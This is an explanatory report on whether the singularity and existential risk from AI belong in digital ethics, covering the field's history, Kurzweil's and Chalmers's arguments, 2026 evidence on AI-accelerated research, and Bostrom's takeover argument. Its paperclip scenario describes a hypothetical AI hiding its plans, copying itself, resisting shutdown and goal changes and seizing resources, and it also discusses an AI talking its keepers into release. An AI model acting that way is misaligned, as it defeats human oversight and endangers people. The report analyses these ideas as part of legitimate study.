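# Do the singularity and existential risk from AI belong within digital ethics?

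## What are digital ethics, the singularity and existential risk?

Digital ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with computing, data, online life and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its questions are about things that already happen, such as companies collecting personal data or using software to decide who gets a loan. Over roughly the last twenty-five years, the field has also had to decide how to treat two much larger ideas, the singularity and existential risk from AI. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI far more intelligent than any person could end humanity. Some philosophers rank these ideas among the most important subjects in the ethics of technology. Others consider them too speculative,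 a job for engineers, or a distraction from the harm AI does today.

### From computer ethics to digital ethics

Applied ethics is the use of moral reasoning on practical questions. Ethics Unwrapped's *Applied Ethics*, a University of Texas teaching page, gives two examples: whether a doctor may end the life of a terminal cancer patient who begs for death, and whether a business owner may bluff in a negotiation. Applied ethics usually deals with decisions like these, where one person does not know what is right, but it can also address larger questions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Applied Ethics, or Practical Ethics* (2018) lists "AI and Digital Ethics" beside business ethics and environmental ethics. Its sample question for AI and digital ethics is whether one may use generative AI to write papers. Its sample question for environmental ethics is whether to curb climate change for the sake of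 future generations, so applied ethicists already deal with people who do not yet exist.

People wrote about the ethics of computers before the field had a name. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in the 1940s that the new machines had immense potential "for good and for evil". Terrell Ward Bynum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, treats Wiener as the field's founder. Wiener apparently never thought of his work as a new branch of ethics, and many of his contemporaries thought him eccentric.

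*The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces the field's first themes, which were privacy, professional duty and the power of information, to the time before computers. A Prussian postal order of 1712 protected the privacy of letters, American electrical engineers adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912, and radio and television showed what propaganda could do. When companies and governments took up data processing in the 1960s, people began to have the same worries about computers. In 1966 the main American association of computer scientists adopted its own guidelines for professional conduct.

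The name "computer ethics" came a decade later. In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that moral problems often became harder or changed character when a computer was involved. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", considered calling it information ethics, and settled on computer ethics. Müller thinks that Deborah Johnson, who worked in the same department as Maner, probably used the phrase first, in a 1978 article for engineers.

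Their disagreement about substance has lasted longer. Maner held that computers create moral problems with no precedent. People usually judge an unfamiliar case by comparing it with a familiar one, but Maner believed that some computer problems have no good comparison. Johnson replied that computers give old problems "a new twist" and that the underlying problems, such as ownership and privacy, stay the same. Müller sides with Maner on at least one point, since he counts existential risk from AI among the issues that did not exist before digital technology.

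Two publications of 1985 turned the subject into a small discipline. One was Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics*, which set the field's agenda for more than a decade with its focus on ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. The other was James Moor's paper *What Is Computer Ethics?*, which argued that a typical problem in the field begins with a "policy vacuum", where computers let people do something new and either no rule exists for it or the existing rules fit badly. Confusion about concepts often underlies the problem. For instance, before people can decide how the law should protect a computer program, they have to work out whether a program is more like a text, a process or an idea.

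Moor also limited the basic problems of computer ethics to those that centrally involve computer technology and leave people uncertain what to do. Stealing computers from an office is wrong, but it isn't such a problem, because the theft only happens to involve computers and everyone knows which rule applies.

*What Is Computer Ethics?*, one of the founding papers of the field, is relevant to the later quarrel over speculation because its main argument for the field's importance was a forecast. Moor argued that computers can take on any activity that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them, so they will spread nearly everywhere, transform work, money, elections and education, and leave policy vacuums behind. He based this forecast on trends that his readers could already see. Moor conceded that not every reader would share this vision, so he added a second argument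 that did not depend on it, which was that people often cannot see what computers are doing. For example, a programmer at a bank had diverted leftover fractions of a cent from customers' interest into a private account, and nobody could easily see it happening.

The name kept changing. From 1999 the philosopher Luciano Floridi developed a much broader "information ethics", in which everything that exists is an informational object with at least some minimal moral worth. Müller finds that label problematic because its users have to explain what "information" is and because librarians use the same phrase for something else. "Computer ethics" began to sound dated as computers changed from visible boxes into hidden parts of phones and cars. "Digital ethics" emphasizes what people do with the technology, and the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, for which Müller wrote this history, adopted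 it. This report uses the term for the whole tradition under all its names. AI ethics is the part that deals with AI systems.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, in contrast to a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, a co-author at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. Many people now use it loosely for any very capable system, and careful definitions also differ on whom the system must match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary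 education. A system could beat the median person on all ten and still fall far short of the 99th percentile. What someone means by saying that AGI has arrived, or is two years away, therefore depends on which standard they use.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains, which puts it well above any of these thresholds. Reaching one of them does not, by definition, lead to superintelligence. The two are usually linked by the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would set off rapid self-improvement.

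The singularity is the supposed point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to predict or control. This definition leaves open whether the outcome is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which Müller revised in 2026, therefore splits the classic story of long-term risk into two steps. First, AI passes human intelligence and slips out of control. Then disaster becomes a serious possibility. Kurzweil accepts the first step and expects things to go well, while Bostrom thinks the danger follows from that step.

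AI safety is technical and policy research on preventing harm from AI systems, especially loss of human control. Much of it concerns alignment, making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. A scheduling assistant that deletes a user's meetings to report a tidy calendar is badly aligned, however capable it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller calls technical AI safety a highly important task, closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it.

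### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, first defined existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local, or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if they cannot. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a national recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, while existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended scope to include future generations and added that the potential at stake is for "desirable" development, but kept the core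 idea.

Human extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe. But Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not the biological species. If people slowly turned into something else that lived well, no existential catastrophe would have happened by his definition.

A permanent tyranny also meets the definition, even though everyone might survive it. Bostrom imagines a repressive world government with surveillance so good that no revolt could succeed. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, compares such an outcome to a lifetime prison sentence, in which the prisoner is alive but has lost the life they could have had. The tyranny must be permanent to count, so Bostrom excludes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, though he calls it extremely horrible and notes that it could well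 be terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

For the same reason, a pandemic from which humanity recovers is not an existential catastrophe, though one that killed everyone would be. The Black Death and the great influenza epidemics killed enormous numbers of people but did not decide the long-term fate of the species. Researchers often classify disasters of this size as "global catastrophic risks", a related term that, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, has no single precise definition.

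Other verdicts are harder to accept than these. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a class of existential catastrophe called permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest control over nature that is feasible. By this definition, a stable, contented world that stopped inventing things would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Many people who dread extinction would not be troubled by that. The verdict makes more sense to someone who already accepts transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Bostrom says the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, because in some classes one cannot tell whether a catastrophe has happened without first judging what a good future is. People can therefore disagree about existential risk because they hold different values, even when they agree on every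 technical fact.

In Bostrom's usage, whether something is a risk depends on what people have reason to believe on the evidence they have. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Calling superintelligence an existential risk in this sense means only that present knowledge does not rule out the disaster, and leaves open how probable it is.

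### Three questions inside "does it belong?"

No authority has defined the scope of digital ethics. Müller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that AI ethics probably still lacks a well-established scope, method or set of canonical works. So nobody can look up whether existential risk belongs in the field, and people who argue about it are often answering different questions.

We can tell whether digital ethics already includes the singularity and existential risk by looking at what its handbooks and journals publish and what its lecturers teach. The field could include these subjects even if it were a mistake to do so.

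The record doesn't show whether this is the kind of question that applied ethics can treat, so we need a test. Moor's burglar example supplies one, and Müller uses much the same test forty years later. On this test, a problem for ethics is a case in which it is unclear what is right, which excludes plain wrongs such as fraud and murder. Killing everyone would plainly be wrong, but it is much less clear how much people alive now should give up to make a remote disaster slightly less likely, or who has the right to run such a risk on behalf of everyone else. How likely the disaster is looks like a question for other disciplines.

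How much attention digital ethics should give existential risk depends on how important the risk is compared with other subjects, because time, money and teaching hours are limited. The Future of Humanity Institute asks whether to help people in need today or reduce existential risk, and first gives the easy answer that we should do both. That answer settles whether the subject belongs in the field, but it doesn't help a lecturer decide how many weeks of a twelve-week course, if any, to spend on extinction.

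In 2023 a group of AI experts and public figures signed a public statement of concern about extinction from AI. The roboticist Noel Sharkey responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", and pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, justice and job interviews. A philosopher who fully agrees with Sharkey can still recognise that digital ethics already includes existential risk, since handbooks in the field have chapters on it. She may also accept Müller's argument that people who reject the case for the risk could be wrong, and that discussing it can be worthwhile even at a very low probability, so she can agree that applied ethics is able to address it. She can still give the subject only half an hour at the end of term, because she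 thinks her students should spend more time on people jailed because of faulty face recognition.

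## What does the singularity thesis claim, and how well does it hold up?

People usually credit the idea of the singularity to I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. The three made different claims, so evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls the first such machine "the last invention that man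 need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on when the feedback loop starts.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people could know about the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared the change to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, but people can solve problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He expected superhuman minds to open a similar gap, and the models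 people now use to think about the future to stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date is still four years away. His version is hard to reconcile with much of what others have written about the singularity. If nobody can predict what comes after it, Kurzweil has no grounds for his confidence about that period, and detailed predictions of doom have the same problem.

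Kurzweil bases his claim on a trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress in information technology is exponential. He plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy over the twentieth century. The curve kept climbing as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he inferred that some new kind of hardware would take over whenever the current one reached its limits. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that date, and kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI.

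Kurzweil could be right and Good wrong if computing keeps getting cheaper for decades but machines never improve themselves. The reverse could happen if AI systems took over AI research after hardware had stopped improving.

### Thirty steps to the Moon

The encyclopedia illustrates exponential growth with a walk in which the first step is one metre long and each later step is twice as long as the one before. According to the encyclopedia, thirty steps take the walker to the Moon, but this is an underestimate. The thirty steps add up to 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so the walker passes it during the twenty-ninth step and ends up nearly three times as far out. She has covered about one kilometre after ten steps and about 1,050 after twenty. People who judge by the early steps badly underestimate the distance because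 the last step alone is a metre longer than all the earlier ones combined.

Kurzweil is right that people underestimate this kind of growth. But the doubling in the puzzle is a given, and a real walker would fail at about the third step. Any real exponential growth needs people to sustain it, and for computer chips that took a great deal of money and a growing number of engineers.

A steady exponential also has no singular point. Any ten steps in a row multiply the walker's distance by roughly a thousand, and the total never becomes infinite. Kurzweil judges that by 2045 the curve will be high enough to transform human life. Something closer to a mathematical singularity requires the doubling time itself to shrink. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes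 two years, the second takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would then take only four years in total. No physical machine could complete that series, but it shows how much more Good's feedback loop could do than a steady exponential, if the loop works.

### How Kurzweil's forecasts have fared

Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would match the computing capacity of the human brain by 2010. In 1999 he estimated that capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The fastest machine of late 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 million billion. Its successor passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013, so his forecast was about three years early. He also expected a $1,000 computer to reach the same capacity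 around 2019, but computers at that price fell short by a factor of hundreds or thousands, depending on the kind of arithmetic counted.

The computing power used to train the largest AI systems, however, grew faster than Kurzweil forecast. He was predicting how much computing power a given sum of money would buy, and AI companies began to spend far larger sums. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the largest systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

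In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. His forecasts about daily life were less accurate. He expected that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictating it. Kurzweil reviewed his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and scored 86 percent of them as right or nearly right. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of them true, and found that most of the predictions for 2019 had failed. Many of these predictions are so vague that people could honestly score them either way.

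Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it will be unable to tell it from a person. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test, but a date that many researchers once thought absurdly early now looks reasonable or even late. Another forecast, that people will be able to upload their minds by 2030, looks much weaker. In 2024, neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't reproduce a working brain.

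Kurzweil has forecast computing power well but has been poor at predicting how people would use it. We can't infer much from this record about his prediction of a singularity in 2045, because none of his forecasts whose dates have passed was about machines improving themselves.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The most careful case for an explosion comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers does without the hardware curve. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

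1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" can mean within decades, so he could be right even if no one living through the change would call it an explosion.

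A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a general loss of interest, or a ban that governments manage to enforce. Chalmers's conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters, so even a lasting worldwide ban on advanced AI wouldn't refute it. His argument would fail if intelligence has a ceiling or if designing better minds gets too hard, since either would make a premise false.

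Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and a working emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers expects programmers to use what he calls an extendible method, which they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody can improve it to produce minds far above the human range. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can add data and computing power or find better algorithms. Brain emulation is less certain, because someone could copy a brain accurately without understanding how to make a better one.

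The third premise contains the explosion and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 generations the newest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the original designer, and the growth has no limit. Suppose instead that each generation manages only half the percentage gain of the one before, first 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 percent above the original designer. Machines build better machines in both cases, so showing that they can do this isn't enough to establish an explosion, which also depends on the size of the successive gains.

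Chalmers thinks the gains would hold up. He says that even among people, small differences in ability have large effects on what they design, citing the difference between Turing and an average person. That example is weak support, because Turing worked before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and a second Turing born today would find that the first had already made the easiest discoveries. Chalmers expected the main obstacles to a singularity to be motivational, with people choosing not to go ahead.

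### Is there one thing called intelligence?

One common objection is that intelligence is not processing power, because fast hardware also needs the right software. By 2013 supercomputers had the capacity that Kurzweil attributed to the brain, but none of them could hold a sensible conversation. The objection is sound, but it has limited force against the singularity thesis. The encyclopedia attributes most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and higher investment, so processing power has at least been a major factor, and it is not a premise of Chalmers's argument.

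The encyclopedia's second objection is that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional. They assume that intelligent agents form a total order, meaning that for any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. But a chess program can beat every living person at chess and still not understand a joke that a six-year-old finds funny, and there is no obvious fact about whether the program or the child is more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues' ten mental faculties raise the same difficulty, since a system could be far above people on seven and below them on three.

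Chalmers anticipated this objection and argued that an explosion needs much less than general intelligence. It needs a self-amplifying ability, one that lets systems build other systems with more of it, and other abilities that people care about must rise with it, at least roughly. The obvious candidate for the self-amplifying ability is skill at AI research. This reply seems logically sound to me, and it splits the thesis into two empirical questions, whether such an ability exists and whether the others would rise with it. AI systems might become superb at improving AI systems while their political judgement improved slowly or not at all.

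### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI systems might improve themselves but disputes the growth assumption. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that decades of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, and that Chalmers and Bostrom offer too little evidence for it. His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so chips kept improving on schedule only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

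Thorstad adds that research has bottlenecks. A program that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish. Thorstad also points to physical limits and to some fields where exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

The chip figures support Thorstad less than they first appear to. Chip density doubled about twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of density. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the density had meant twice the research effort, progress would have sped up even though each new idea took more effort than the last. That is a large assumption, and AI research may not have the same ratio as chip-making.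 But the example shows that an explosion isn't ruled out just because ideas get harder to find. It depends on whether a doubling of AI capability adds more research effort than the next doubling requires.

Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis lacks support, which is a weaker claim than saying it is false. When he wrote, hardly anyone had measured the relevant quantities.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

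There are now some measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. A year later, METR sent staff into Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was already speeding up its research. Over eleven weeks, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

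METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. An index that combines many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models alone would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, while the unreleased ones fit a lasting increase.

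It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So there is decent public evidence for the speed-up, but the 80 percent figure rests on the judgement of a few well-placed people.

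Anthropic has set its own threshold for this kind of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an incentive to sound impressive, though it also had a legal reason to be careful.

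OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, which comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of the loss on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

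Ordinary human research could explain the sevenfold acceleration without an intelligence explosion. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The record is compatible with this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so any recovery would look steep by comparison. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in those years through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note on the opposite mismatch, in which the loss has now broken its trend but two broader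 indices of capability have not. The OpenAI record is good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, but it is much weaker than METR's work at Anthropic as evidence that AI is causing the acceleration.

### From faster research to an explosion

An explosion requires the speed-up in progress to keep growing, so a single doubling of the pace does not qualify. If Anthropic's research continued at twice the old speed, ten years of progress would take five, but Good's loop would have run once and stopped.

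Cotra thinks it could, and she starts by estimating how much AI must already be helping. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the output then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, and raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Such reports deserve some suspicion, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR experiment believed AI had made them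 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

If Cotra is roughly right, ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad claims, but progress accelerated anyway because AI added labour faster than the difficulty grew. Because ideas keep getting harder to find and human staff numbers are growing at about the old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double speed. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds instead, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation.

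Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first stage has turned out much stronger than he expected. On the second, the recent doubling refutes the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would stop labour from helping much. It doesn't rule out that the shortage will begin to matter later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible worry.

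People are also still involved in improving AI. Good imagined a machine that would start improving itself after it surpassed people at everything, whereas the acceleration at Anthropic began with systems that fall short of that. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

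The remaining human work may be the hardest to automate, because some of it is hard to grade. For example, a researcher has to judge whether a higher benchmark score means a better AI system or only one that has learned to do well on the benchmark. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post, uses a simple model of AI research to test how much this matters. In the model, AI outperforms the top human experts in June 2027 if it improves at such judgements as fast as at other research decisions, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate. Nobody has measured the true rate, and METR's index can't provide it, because the index covers only tasks with clear answers.

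## How did Bostrom argue from superintelligence to human extinction?

Nick Bostrom built his case over about a decade. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that the first superintelligence might be unstoppable, and gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he explained why high intelligence need not bring good goals, and why very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) joined these ideas to the problem of how people could control such a machine. Even there he wrote only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument", as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Any numbered version is therefore somebody's reconstruction. This one stays close to Bostrom's texts:

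1. People may well build a superintelligence.
2. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all opposition.
3. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including goals that give no weight to human life (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources, and people are both a possible threat and a source of resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
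5. Unless its makers first solve the control problem, they will fail to give it a safe goal or to keep it confined.
6. So the default outcome of building a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, probably human extinction.

"Default" means what happens if nobody takes effective steps to prevent extinction, so Bostrom is not predicting that it will occur. Gregor Betz, who formally mapped the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), words the conclusion even more cautiously, as a "plausible" default outcome. Bostrom also relies less on the singularity thesis than Kurzweil does, because his argument holds whether superintelligence arrives in 2045 or 2545.

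### The paperclip machine

Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in the 2003 paper, first to show that a machine's motives need not resemble human ones. Later he describes how well-meaning programmers could design the goal badly, leading the superintelligence to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Chen (2014) writes in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom invented the case to expose the habit of imagining such machines as very clever human nerds. Paperclips suit this purpose because they are dull. A goal such as curing cancer or winning wars would bring emotions into the example, according to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022).

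Suppose a stationery company tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. At first the system is no cleverer than its engineers, and it finds cheaper wire and stops the machines from jamming. Then it improves itself until it is superintelligent. It can predict that people would rather have food than paperclips, but its goal gives no weight to their preferences, which is an example of orthogonality. It also works out that the engineers would switch it off or change its goal if they knew its plans, and that either would mean fewer paperclips. So it hides the plans, copies itself to other computers and starts to acquire steel, energy and land, as instrumental convergence predicts. By the time the engineers notice, it has better weapons than any government, which gives it a decisive advantage. It covers the farmland with factories, and everyone starves.

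The story would end differently if any of the premises were false. If the machine had no decisive advantage, the army would shut down the factory. If intelligence led to good goals, the machine would stop making paperclips. If goals did not converge on self-protection and acquiring resources, it would let the engineers switch it off. And if the engineers had solved the control problem, it would have stopped when the company had enough paperclips.

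The paperclip example is slightly misleading about instrumental convergence, because the machine needs metal for the paperclips themselves. Bostrom's other example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi, shows the idea better. Digits aren't made of anything, but calculating more of them takes more computers, which require metal, energy and space.

A modest goal would not necessarily make the machine safe. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and calculates a 99.9 percent probability that it counted correctly. A recount raises this to 99.99 percent, and another to 99.999 percent. Each gain is a tenth of the last but never zero, so a machine that maximises its expected success, and has no better option, will keep building better counting equipment forever. Bostrom adds that this happens only if the extra checking uses nothing the machine is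 designed to conserve. Engineers could avoid the problem by designing the machine to conserve resources, or to stop once the probability is high enough, if they anticipate it in time.

### Would the first superintelligence have rivals?

Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage depends on speed. In 2003 he thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe one way this could happen, which they call computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers struggle to find the right software, there will already be enough computers to run an enormous number of copies when they find it. AI systems could soon outnumber people. A project a few months ahead of its competitors might complete the step to superintelligence before they had properly started it, and then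 invent technologies that nobody else had, which on Bostrom's list include weapons that could disarm a nuclear power.

Keeping the machine on an isolated computer with only a text screen might not help, because it could talk its keepers into releasing it. Bostrom mentions "preliminary experimental evidence" for this, referring to a role-playing game by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was among the first to warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky played the captive AI in a text chat and persuaded the other player to let him out. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders can learn very little from the result.

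But if AI improves gradually, several companies and governments will have systems of similar strength, and each could keep the others in check. AI has so far improved over years and in several companies at once, which fits gradual improvement among rivals better than a jump within days. Bostrom concedes in the 2012 paper that powerful rivals would complicate a superintelligence's reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

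The conclusion can hold even if no single AI system becomes dominant, though. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an AI system might overpower humanity even if it were superior in only a few strategically important areas. Rivalry between AI systems would not necessarily protect people either. European empires limited one another's power for centuries while they conquered much of the rest of the world. Bostrom could replace the premise that one system gains a decisive advantage with the weaker premise that AI systems together will become more powerful than humanity, and his argument would be nearly as strong.

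### Does intelligence bring better goals?

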